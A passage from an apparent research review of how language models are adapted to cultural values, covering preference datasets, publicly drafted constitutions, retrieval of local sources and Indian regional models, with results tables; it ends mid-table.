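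Community Alignment told annotators to rely on their own opinion and ignore what others might value. This is almost the opposite of CARE's instruction to rate how well an answer fits a culture. A young Indian might correctly judge that one answer follows local custom and still prefer another. Models therefore learn different things from the two datasets, and disagreement that would count as an error in CARE is part of what Community Alignment is meant to record.

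The sample for the dataset was much less representative than the one for the survey. Zhang and colleagues hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour. All of them needed enough English to read the task instructions and explain their choices in English. Of the annotators in India, 69% were men, 74% were between 18 and 34, and more than 80% had a post-secondary qualification. People over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call, which made them harder to recruit.

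A second round of recruitment brought in more people from under-represented groups. Zhang and colleagues also selected a subset of 2,215 annotators that roughly matches each country's target population in age, gender and ethnicity. They could not do the same for education, and they warn against treating even this smaller group as representative.

### Training on Community Alignment

Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the Indian and Brazilian parts of Community Alignment, as a comparison for their own dataset, PLURAL. They gave the models 900 practical dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses by merit or equally. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine scales from GLOBE, an international study of middle managers. Training on Community Alignment moderately reduced the error, measured as the average gap between the model's scores and the country's, for India but not for Brazil.

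This result doesn't show that Community Alignment is poor data. The test checks whether a model resembles a national average, while the annotators gave personal opinions, mostly about everyday matters. Zhang and colleagues had found that people in different countries chose much the same range of answers to such requests. The data may therefore have contained little about Brazil's average for a model to learn, even if they are good for adapting a model to individual Brazilians.

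PLURAL is a preference dataset designed to reflect national values. Agarwal and colleagues started with responses to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the WVS with its European counterpart. They gave a language model each respondent's demographic details and answers to a group of related questions. The model then invented a realistic request for advice, an answer the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. The released version has about 500,000 comparisons, based on 100 people from each of 20 countries.

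Training on PLURAL reduced the error by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe in between. Telling the model the user's country reduced it by 1.4 to 6.3%. The survey answers also mattered. In a comparison for India, PLURAL reduced the error by 18.1%, while an equal amount of synthetic data based on invented personas reduced it by 7.0%. GLOBE is independent of the survey behind the training data, which makes this a fairer test than those in many earlier studies. However, GPT-5 Mini scored the results and was also one of the three models that wrote the training examples.

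Human evaluators gave the PLURAL model more modest support. Agarwal and colleagues showed them pairs of answers and asked which was more typical of values in their country. Indian evaluators chose the PLURAL model's answer over the Community Alignment model's 62% of the time, while Brazilian evaluators chose it 52% of the time, which is no clear preference. The researchers had picked the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

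The models that Agarwal and colleagues trained for different countries also differed much less than the countries do, retaining only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone retained 30%. The training data had kept much more of the difference, since a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from their synthetic preferences alone 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five countries.

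## Constitutions drafted with public input

A preference dataset records which answers people chose but usually not why. A constitution puts the reasons into a written list of principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", which a model uses to judge answers during training. People can read, debate and vote on these principles, which would be hard with thousands of comparisons. The best-documented experiment with a publicly drafted constitution took place in 2023–24 and involved only Americans. It changed some of a model's behaviour, but the principles were too general to convey much about how any community lives.

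### How principles train a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced this kind of training in 2022 as Constitutional AI. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes its two stages. The process starts with a model that human feedback has made helpful but not necessarily harmless. In the first stage, this model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticises each answer against the principles and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become data for fine-tuning.

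In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each prompt. A judge, which is also a language model, sees both answers and one principle drawn at random from the constitution, and picks A or B as in a multiple-choice question. The training label depends on the probability that the judge gives to each letter:

label for A = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)].

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label for A is 0.75, a clear but not certain preference. The rest of the process works like preference tuning with human judgments. People still judge helpfulness, while the model judges harmlessness.

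The judge model has to interpret each principle using what it has already learned. If the principle is to be respectful and the user is in Cairo, the judge applies whatever standard of respect it has learned for Cairo. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) note in *Living constitutions* that the capabilities of the model giving such feedback limit the feedback's quality. A constitution can therefore specify which values a model should favour, but it adds local knowledge only if someone writes that knowledge into the principles.

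### From a public statement to a principle

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to let members of the public write the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't allow them to match for race. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced many unusable submissions. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already following the subject.

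Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as keeping up with current events.

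The next step was to find statements with broad support. Using the votes, the team placed participants on a two-dimensional map of opinion and divided them into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then calculated a score called group-aware consensus for each statement:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About three quarters of all participants support it, so it would easily win an ordinary vote, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, well below the cut-off of 0.723. Even a statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would just miss the cut-off, at 0.72.

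Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, because they expected the training to work best with a document of similar length.

Three statements about disability show how the public's words became principles. One was that AI should be accessible for people with disabilities, another that it should be adaptable and flexible, and the third that it should be understanding. None of the team's 21 examples had mentioned disability. Three researchers independently looked for overlapping statements, agreed on how to combine them, and merged these three into one. They then reworded it as principle 14 of 75, an instruction to the judge to choose the response that was "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

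Rewording could also change a statement's meaning. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass". The team expanded this into a rule that the AI should never sexually harass users, and the final principle was to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaced a ban on an act with a comparison of two answers by how users might see them.

### What changed in the trained model

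Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the 75 public principles, and the other the 58 in Anthropic's standard constitution at the time. About half of the ideas appeared in both. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. The table shows each model's knowledge and mathematics scores and its ratings from people who chatted with both. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a higher number means more wins in paired comparisons.

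| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Changing the constitution had almost no effect on capability. Huang and colleagues also describe the models as equivalent in harmlessness, although the difference was barely statistically significant. The gap was small, at 22 Elo points, which on the usual scale means that people preferred the standard model about 53% of the time.

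The public model was less biased than the standard one in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social bias, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. BBQ asks about people in situations where the text doesn't give enough information for an answer, so a model that picks someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Principle 14 may have contributed little to the disability result, because the judge applied only one randomly chosen principle at a time, and this one would have guided about one comparison in 75 if all were equally likely. The many principles about fairness and impartiality could have had more influence. Only one model was trained on each constitution, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

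OpinionQA, a test based on American opinion surveys, measures how closely a model's answers match those of different political groups. Neither constitution moved the model closer to conservatives or liberals than the other did. The public model matched every group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The same tendency might explain some of its success on BBQ, where declining to guess is often the right answer.

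The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the two constitutions. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model said it had no view. Another principle, which favoured responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", led the public model to make a false claim. When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said that it was constantly learning. The standard model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training.

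Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) later used the 75 public principles to test versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on ratings from Prism. GPT-5.2 ranked the versions' responses under each principle. Versions trained on ratings from people selected or weighted to resemble the US adult population ranked above the version trained on all of Prism. This suggests that the choice of raters affects how well a model fits an American public's principles, though the evidence depends on GPT-5.2's interpretation of them.

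### General principles and local norms

The experiment shows that public input can change a model's general manner, such as how readily it gives opinions. It provides little evidence of deeper cultural adaptation. All the participants lived in the United States, the opinion test was American, and none of the tests measured whether the model understood the norms of a particular community.

The principles also contain little about such norms. Principle 70 favours the response that is "most courteous" and shows good manners "in every scenario". This is even broader than the values in the NormAd test, and those values helped GPT-4 far less than the exact rules did. A model could follow the principle and still wrongly praise a dinner guest in Egypt for clearing the plate.

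Anthropic's standard constitution mentions other cultures more often than the public one. Four of its principles are meant to keep the model from offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, but they don't specify what those people would find offensive. The team had included respect for non-Western perspectives among its 21 example statements, but no principle in the public constitution mentions it. The statement may have scored too low, or the team may have merged it into a general principle about accepting "all different types of people".

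The consensus score also removed some of the subjects on which cultures differ most. Participants voted on one statement that AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the constitution doesn't settle the question, which is close to Hofstede's contrast between individualism and collectivism. When a constitution doesn't address a question, the model will follow whatever tendency it picked up from the rest of its training.

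Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, or asking them to judge specific cases. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, makes a similar point by comparing language models to judges. A legal rule becomes clearer as courts apply it to different cases, and later judges use those decisions as precedents. A community could also supply precedents, such as its ruling on the guest who clears the plate. These precedents would make the constitution more specific, but someone would have to write and update many cases.

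### OpenAI, Switzerland and Denmark

OpenAI, whose Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, asked people to judge cases instead of writing principles. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, reviewed conversations on subjects where people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. Three answers were meant to reflect different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their own language.

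A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. The 80% figure is an average, and it depends partly on how the model interpreted the Model Spec, which OpenAI concedes has no single objective reading. The exercise looked for preferences that the participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research.

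OpenAI used the disagreements with the document to propose changes. A reasoning model generated some proposals and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants', while a researcher drafted others after reading the responses. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, a concern the automated method had missed. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants or report how a model trained on the revised document behaved.

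Swiss researchers trained a model on a national constitution called the Swiss AI Charter. The technical report *Apertus* (2025), on a family of open models with the same name, describes the charter's 11 articles, which were inspired by values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. The researchers wrote the articles and then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow them. When neutral answers were excluded, an average of 97.3% agreed.

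Such high agreement doesn't show that the Charter is distinctively Swiss. Its articles cover matters such as accurate answers, courtesy and preventing harm, which people in many countries would probably support, and the survey had no foreign respondents for comparison. Respondents ranked the article on verified facts and sound reasoning as the most important by a wide margin. They ranked the article on collective decision-making, which perhaps has the closest connection to Swiss political tradition, among the least important.

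The Charter's role in training was limited to controversial subjects. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, read the whole Charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. To get a finer score, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it:

score = Σ k · p(k).

If the judge gave 7 and 8 equal probability, the answer scored 7.5. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs, and the final rankings guided the training. To check the judge, the researchers had a model make a good answer progressively worse and tested whether the scores fell. This check shows that the judge can recognise poor answers, but it doesn't test for Swiss values. The models' published scores on cultural tests can't isolate the Charter's effect on values, because they measure factual knowledge of Switzerland and other places and compare finished models.

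In Denmark, Beltoft and colleagues have proposed a constitution that citizens would keep revising, and offer starting points for a first version. They tested the procedure in a simulation but have not trained a model on it. The Danish and Swiss projects are both national, and the Swiss public approved a text that researchers had already written. Constitutions for language models written by Indigenous, religious or local communities appear to be even rarer than national ones.

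### The case for public drafting

The strongest arguments for public drafting concern who has the right to set the rules, and would apply even if the resulting model scored no better on any test. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that AI systems increasingly exercise power over people, for instance by influencing what they can say online or which public services they receive. People accept power more readily when they see it as legitimate, meaning they believe those who hold it have a right to it. Abiri sees two obstacles to legitimacy in AI.

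One obstacle is that people can't see how an AI system reaches its decisions. A public list of principles helps by showing which values the developer was aiming for, but it doesn't reveal the reasons for any particular answer. The other obstacle is that AI isn't a member of a political community. A judge or an official belongs to the same community as the people affected by a decision and has to justify it in terms they recognise. When a private company writes principles for everyone, it asks the public to trust its political choices.

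Abiri therefore proposes that the public in each jurisdiction draft a constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers of the most advanced models would be required or strongly encouraged by incentives to use it in training, whether their systems served governments or private customers. Abiri's argument depends on constitution-based training working as its developers claim, which experiments so far only partly support.

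Beltoft and colleagues add that a country that doesn't write its own AI constitution is likely to get models that follow the norms of the companies that built them. Those companies design models for use everywhere, with no particular country's laws or democratic traditions in mind.

Public drafting can also give a false impression of public control. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which distinguishes consultations that officials may ignore from arrangements that give citizens real power. OpenAI's exercise was a consultation, because the company decided which changes to make. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the votes determined which statements went into the constitution, but the researchers set the rules, removed statements and wrote the final text.

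### Majority rule and minorities

A vote can give a constitution democratic authority while imposing the majority's norms on everyone else. This is a serious problem for cultural adaptation, because the communities that models serve poorly are often minorities within their own countries. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people may accept principles they dislike if the process was fair, but a community that is always outnumbered may not consider equal votes fair.

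Group-aware consensus is a partial answer, but it protects only groups that the software detects, and in Huang and colleagues' experiment there were just two. Suppose a religious community makes up 2% of each group, and all its members oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The score is

0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96,

which would tie with the highest score in the experiment. Separate constitutions for smaller communities would give such a group more influence, though each community would then have to decide who may speak for it.

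Beltoft and colleagues propose keeping minority positions in the constitution. Most provisions, including those based on human rights, would be "settled". A provision would be "contested" if people still disagreed about it after an informed discussion, the disagreement was about values rather than facts, and it divided identifiable groups rather than individuals. The constitution would include a main version of that provision and one or more minority versions with equal standing, and would record who proposed each and why. A third category, "underdetermined", would leave some questions open, such as what to do when the laws of two countries conflict.

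Under this scheme, the constitution could keep both sides of the conflict between individual liberty and the common good. A model might explain both positions, follow the main version by default and the minority version in some settings, or refer the decision to a person. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to the developers. It isn't clear how well existing training methods would handle two opposing versions of a principle, since a judge that must choose between answers A and B can't easily apply both.

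People could also use the written record to notice if the same community lost every time. The committee that drafts the main text would draft the minority versions too, to reduce the risk that they are badly written. But someone has to choose the committee and the rules before any public process can begin, and Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can authorise those first choices democratically.

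Their simulation instead tested what happens when people try to sabotage the constitution. It had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers who were all assumed to be honest. The process withstood attempts to insert harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens were malicious. Flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement did less harm to the text, but created a backlog that kept out many good proposals. The simulation treats every provision as objectively harmful or harmless, so it is a poor guide to disputes about values.

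The result also depends heavily on trusting the developers. When at least three quarters of citizens were malicious, a committee with 25% developer seats typically produced a constitution in which almost every provision was harmful. Raising the developers' share to 75% removed nearly all the harmful provisions, but citizens could no longer outvote the developers.

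## Retrieval of local sources

Retrieval adds passages from local sources, such as books on manners, to a model's prompt. Such a book might include the custom that a dinner guest in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate, which is too specific for a national constitution. Retrieval works well when a question has a factual answer that someone has written down. There is much less evidence that it changes how a model writes or what it treats as appropriate.

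### One question from search to answer

*CORAL* (Lee, Song and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a Korean multiple-choice question about how many times the family bows during *jesa*, the rite in which families honour their ancestors. The correct answer is twice.

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and later does the same with the question. The system then ranks the passages by their similarity to the question:

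similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q is the list for the question and d the list for a passage. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The system puts the best matches, often five, into the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

When the search for *jesa* covered Wikipedia in 13 languages, the best matches were all slightly off the subject, and none described the bowing. One explained that Korean rites honour either nature or ancestors, another described a child's first birthday, and a third mentioned the rites held at the Chuseok festival. A search that prioritised suitable languages found a Korean page stating that the person who leads the rite bows twice.

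Sometimes the right page isn't in the collection. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, asked models to name Ethiopia's most popular sports team. The options were "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose Real Madrid, but the answer is "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee club. None of the passages retrieved from the researchers' collection of about 468,000 documents mentioned the club. Some versions of the system still answered correctly after receiving a general passage about sport in Ethiopia, perhaps because it acted as a cultural prompt and led the model to rule out foreign teams.

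A page about the wrong country can also outrank a suitable one. When Lee, Song and Kang's system looked for the US region that people associate with oil, its first search returned pages about oil towns in Algeria and Albania. The more common risk is that American material crowds out material about other countries. In Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' collection, about 19% of the entries from one source and 25% of those from another, CultureBank, concerned the United States.

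A model may misuse a relevant passage in its prompt. On NormAd, the test of social situations, some passages matched only the country or only the situation, and these could lead models to a wrong answer. A model can also ignore a good passage. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues instructed their models to fall back on their own knowledge if the passages didn't help, but a model with little knowledge of a culture may be bad at identifying which passages help.

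### A curated collection and a web search

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested retrieval from a collection that combined four sources: summaries of Wikipedia articles; names of dishes, landmarks and art forms; CultureBank's descriptions of customs; and a list of stereotypes. They used three small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. In one version, the model first discarded any passages it judged irrelevant. They also connected Gemini to Google's search engine, which wasn't possible for the other two models.

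Web search clearly helped Gemini on multiple-choice questions from both BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, and NormAd. On BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia, its accuracy rose from 60.3% to 74.2%, compared with 62.9% for the best version of the curated collection. The collection's benefits were less consistent. It helped GPT-4o mini on BLEnD but didn't help OLMo. On NormAd, it helped GPT-4o mini when the question named only the country, but not when the question also supplied the relevant value.

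Web search, however, increased stereotyping. In about 4,600 questions, the researchers described a person with one word, such as "a fighter", and asked which of four nationalities the person had. The only correct response was to express uncertainty. Gemini avoided stereotypes best without retrieval, and with web search it chose the stereotyped nationality much more often. The curated collection did less harm than web search, although it contained 6,871 sentences about stereotypes. That may be because the idea in each sentence is labelled as a stereotype, while a web page can present the same idea as a fact.

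Neither the collection nor the web search made a significant difference to human ratings. Gemini wrote stories from prompts such as one about a guest bringing a suitable gift to a friend's house. Nine people from each of ten countries rated stories set in their own country from 0 to 4 for how culturally informed they were, without knowing which method had produced them. The study was large enough to detect a modest effect, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. However, web search sometimes led Gemini to summarise what a story might contain instead of telling it, which lowered the ratings for reasons unrelated to culture.

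Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it. One of their prompts asked for a story set in Mexico in which people of different ages eat together and behave in a socially acceptable way. The version based on web search included more dishes than the one without it, with *mole poblano*, green enchiladas and *pozole*, but its description of manners could still fit a family meal almost anywhere. The children are "respectful and attentive" and the adults share their wisdom.

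### Changing where the system looks

Rewording a search does little good if the collection doesn't contain the answer. Lee, Song and Kang therefore designed CORAL to change both the wording and the sources. A large language model plays two roles, planner and critic, and a separate, smaller model writes the final answer. The planner reads the question and chooses up to three of 13 language editions of Wikipedia. After the search, the critic gives each passage four scores from 0 to 5, for relevance, usefulness, clarity, and compatibility with the language and culture of the question. The total is

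total = relevance + 0.5 × (usefulness + clarity + compatibility).

CORAL keeps a passage only if every score is at least 2 and the total is at least 6. A general article on Korean rites might get 3 for relevance, 1 for usefulness, 3 for clarity and 5 for compatibility. Its total would be 3 + 0.5 × (1 + 3 + 5) = 7.5, but CORAL would reject it because its usefulness score is below 2.

The critic then decides whether the remaining passages are enough to answer the question. If not, it explains what is missing, and the planner chooses other languages, rewrites the search or does both. In the oil example, the critic rejected everything from the first search. The planner then changed the search to the "oil industry" in the United States, which found several pages on Texas. Most questions needed only one or two rounds.

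The table shows accuracy when Llama 3.2 3B wrote the answers. The first three columns cover BLEnD, grouped by how much digital text exists in the local language. The low-resource group includes Amharic, Assamese and Hausa. The last column covers questions on Korean culture from the CLIcK test.

| Wikipedia editions searched | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource | Korean culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
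| None | 55.7 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 48.1 |
| Local language only | 51.9 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 53.5 |
| English only | 56.8 | 65.5 | 71.3 | 56.1 |
| All 13 | 56.6 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 50.8 |
| All 13, with passages translated into English | 57.8 | 66.8 | 69.8 | 53.8 |
| CORAL's choice | 61.8 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 58.9 |

CORAL beat the best of the simpler searches by 4 points in the low-resource group and 1.5 in the high-resource group. Searching only the local-language Wikipedia made BLEnD scores worse than no retrieval. Small editions of Wikipedia contain little about everyday life, and a poorly matched passage can mislead the model. BLEnD's questions were also in English, so the system had to match them with passages in another language.

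CORAL often made up for missing pages with pages in a larger language from the same region. For questions about West Java, it searched the Indonesian edition as well as the Sundanese one. This seems to have worked well, since accuracy rose from 58.0% to 66.8%, but it carries the same risk as Palm's use of writers from neighbouring countries. For other regions, there was little to find. With Qwen3 8B generating the answers, CORAL's accuracy on questions about northern Nigeria was 53.0%, the same as without retrieval.

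Part of CORAL's advantage may come from what the large model learned in training. The planner and critic had 120 or 235 billion parameters, while the models that wrote the answers had between 1 and 14 billion. The critic could see the answer options, so if it had already learned that Koreans bow twice, it could favour a passage that said so. Lee, Song and Kang didn't report how well the large model would have done if it had answered the questions directly.

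The choice of passages matters. Qwen3 8B averaged 66.1% on BLEnD without retrieval, 64.2% to 65.6% with simpler searches, and 68.6% with CORAL. Passages help less when a model already has more of the relevant knowledge, and bad ones can do more harm.

### When the archive contains the answer

*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested retrieval when a source was certain to exist. It used LatamQA, a set of 5,848 questions about Latin American music, food, crafts and other subjects. Each question came from a Spanish Wikipedia article, and the system searched those same articles. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 60.2% correctly without retrieval and 93.4% with the five best passages.

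The researchers then replaced the passages with a knowledge graph, a network of short statements that each link two things by a relation, such as "pozole is a dish from Mexico". Another model extracted the statements from the articles. Giving Qwen the statements that best matched the question raised its accuracy to only 75.6%, because breaking an article into such short statements loses much of its content.

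A more elaborate system, G-Retriever, selects a connected part of the graph and turns it into a soft prompt, the kind of trained list of numbers that Masoud and colleagues used in place of words. It reached 89.7%, slightly below ordinary retrieval, even though it needed training on other questions from the same dataset and ordinary retrieval did not. On food, G-Retriever did better, with 93.0% against 87.4% for ordinary retrieval, perhaps because many food articles use similar words, which makes them hard to tell apart in an ordinary search.

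The graph's main advantage is that it added less text to each prompt, about 875 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 2,814 for the passages. However, extracting the statements cost about €72. Poulenard and colleagues also point out that short statements are easy to inspect, update and trace to their sources.

These scores are close to the best that retrieval could achieve, since the collection contained the article that answered each question. Nobody can guarantee that in ordinary use. Even this collection had 1,306 articles on music but only 140 on crafts. Poulenard and colleagues note that Wikipedia favours what people have documented over what they pass on by word of mouth, and suggest that members of the culture would have to help fill the gap.

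The Hakka, a minority in Taiwan with their own language, have an unusually well-documented culture. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) draws on reference books, online archives and a Ministry of Education knowledge base. A model drafted questions from this material, and experts in Hakka language and culture reviewed them, leaving 10,158. The questions fall into six types, from remembering facts to creating something new. The table gives average accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

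| Type of question | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | 71.6 | 94.3 | 22.7 |
| Understanding | 85.0 | 95.0 | 10.0 |
| Applying | 80.6 | 91.0 | 10.4 |
| Analysing | 81.5 | 90.7 | 9.3 |
| Evaluating | 85.3 | 90.8 | 5.5 |
| Creating | 83.6 | 85.8 | 2.2 |

The benefit was largest for recalling facts and almost disappeared for creative tasks, such as designing an art exhibition to promote Hakka heritage. But every question was multiple-choice, so the models only had to pick the idea that experts considered most suitable. Lee, Chang and colleagues suggest in one passage that retrieved text limits originality and in another that it can improve creative work. Their test can't settle this, because the models never created anything. The smaller gain could mean that recognising a sensible exhibition plan doesn't require much knowledge of the Hakka.

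### Writing the norm instead of finding it

A user who asks for sunscreen advice in a place where people dress modestly may also need advice on clothing. A search for "sunscreen" is unlikely to find the local dress code, because the question doesn't mention clothes. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to work out which norms apply to a situation. A second model, the responder, reads the question and those norms and writes the answer.

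The training data started from 610 norms in 124 countries and regions. For many of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three scenes, one before anyone has acted, one in which a person follows the norm and one in which a person breaks it. In scenes for the Egyptian rule about leaving food, for instance, the guest might be about to finish the meal, leave a little or clear the plate. The norm generator, a version of Qwen3.5 9B, learned to state the same rule for all three scenes. This teaches it to infer the norm from the situation rather than from what the characters do.

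The team tested the answers on cultural questions from two datasets, SafeWorld and CultureBank, with a smaller Qwen model as the responder. GPT-5.6 Luna compared each answer with a reference norm. Coverage is the share of answers that contain at least one claim matching the reference. Faithfulness also takes account of everything else in the answer:

faithfulness = (1/N) Σ mᵢ / max(nᵢ, 1),

where N is the number of answers, nᵢ is the number of claims about norms in answer i and mᵢ is the number that match. An answer with four such claims, one of them a match, counts towards coverage but gets only 0.25 for faithfulness. The table gives coverage first and then faithfulness, both as percentages.

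| Help given to the responder | SafeWorld | CultureBank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 / 31.7 | 81.3 / 17.2 |
| Norms found by keyword search | 50.9 / 30.8 | 45.3 / 13.5 |
| Fine-tuning of the responder | 58.8 / 39.1 | 78.7 / 34.9 |
| Norms from an untrained generator shown three examples | 74.1 / 49.3 | 74.9 / 23.7 |
| Norms from the trained generator | 76.8 / 53.2 | 81.6 / 28.1 |

Generated norms worked much better than retrieved ones, but this was a poor test of retrieval. The search covered only 2,016 statements from the generator's training data, so many questions had no suitable match. A good library of local sources might do much better. On both datasets, adding retrieved norms also gave worse results than adding none, which again shows that an irrelevant passage can harm an answer.

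Training the generator may also matter less than the table suggests. Two people scored answers to 50 SafeWorld questions. They found a matching norm in 73% of the answers that used the trained generator and 75% of those that used the untrained one with three examples. The difference is too small to mean much. In the full automated test, Claude Opus 5.5, without any special training, achieved higher coverage on SafeWorld than the trained generator. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking a capable model to state the relevant norms before the question is answered, which is a form of elicitation.

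A norm generator also has no source to cite. If it invents a custom, the responder will probably repeat it, and the user can't check where it came from. Zhang, Li and colleagues add that it may present a common practice as an obligation, and recommend letting users contest or decline its advice.

### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

A community can correct an error in a retrieved page, and the next answer can use the new version. Removing an error that a model learned in fine-tuning usually requires more training. Retrieval can also let users see which page an answer relied on, so they can judge whether a community member or a visitor wrote it.

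Retrieval could also give communities more control over their knowledge. In principle, an organisation like Te Hiku Media could let a model search its archive without letting a company train on it, and could later withdraw a document. The company running the model would still see any text the search returned, so the community would need an agreement about copying and storage. None of these five studies tested this arrangement.

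Retrieval also avoids the lasting damage that fine-tuning can do to all of a model's answers, because it does not change the weights. A bad passage affects only one answer. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, fine-tuning the responder lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of social knowledge from 94.0% to 83.5%, while with retrieved norms it stayed at about 94%. However, retrieval requires a longer prompt for every question and sometimes several rounds of searching.

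For facts about a culture, retrieval is usually the better choice when good sources exist. Its effect on values is less clear, because none of the five studies measured whether it brings a model's values closer to a community's. The Google researchers' human ratings also suggest that extra facts don't automatically change how a model writes. A document can supply the fact that many families expect adult children to care for their parents, but it doesn't determine how much weight the model gives that expectation when a user asks whether to take a job abroad.

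Fine-tuning can change such defaults, though the gains so far have been uneven. Retrieval relies on the model's existing judgment about whether a rule applies and how much it matters. That judgment can be poor even when the rule is correct, as Rao and colleagues found with NormAd's neutral scenes.

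## Regional models and cultural content across the training stages

Retrieval does not change a model's judgment, and fine-tuning usually starts from a finished model. Adaptation may therefore fail because it comes after most of the training. One response is to build a regional model, trained or fine-tuned for the languages and users of one country or region. Governments fund some of these projects, and supporters often call the results "sovereign" models.

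Supporters expect such models to capture a culture as well as a language. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture" (quoted in Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*). But many regional models are foreign models with extra training in local languages, so they too are adapted late in training.

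### Six Indian models and six global ones

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether regional training had brought models closer to Indian culture. It compared six models for Indian users, with 7 to 24 billion weights, to six global models, including GPT-4o and the models that several of the Indian ones were trained from. It tested knowledge with CulturalBench, norms with NormAd, and values with the WVS cultural map and 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans give clearly different answers.

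Regional training did little to improve the models' answers about India. The table gives the share of correct answers on CulturalBench for four Indian models and the global models they came from.

| Global model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra 7B | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.69 → 0.59 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata 7B | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.70 |
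| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta 8B | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.82 → 0.74 |
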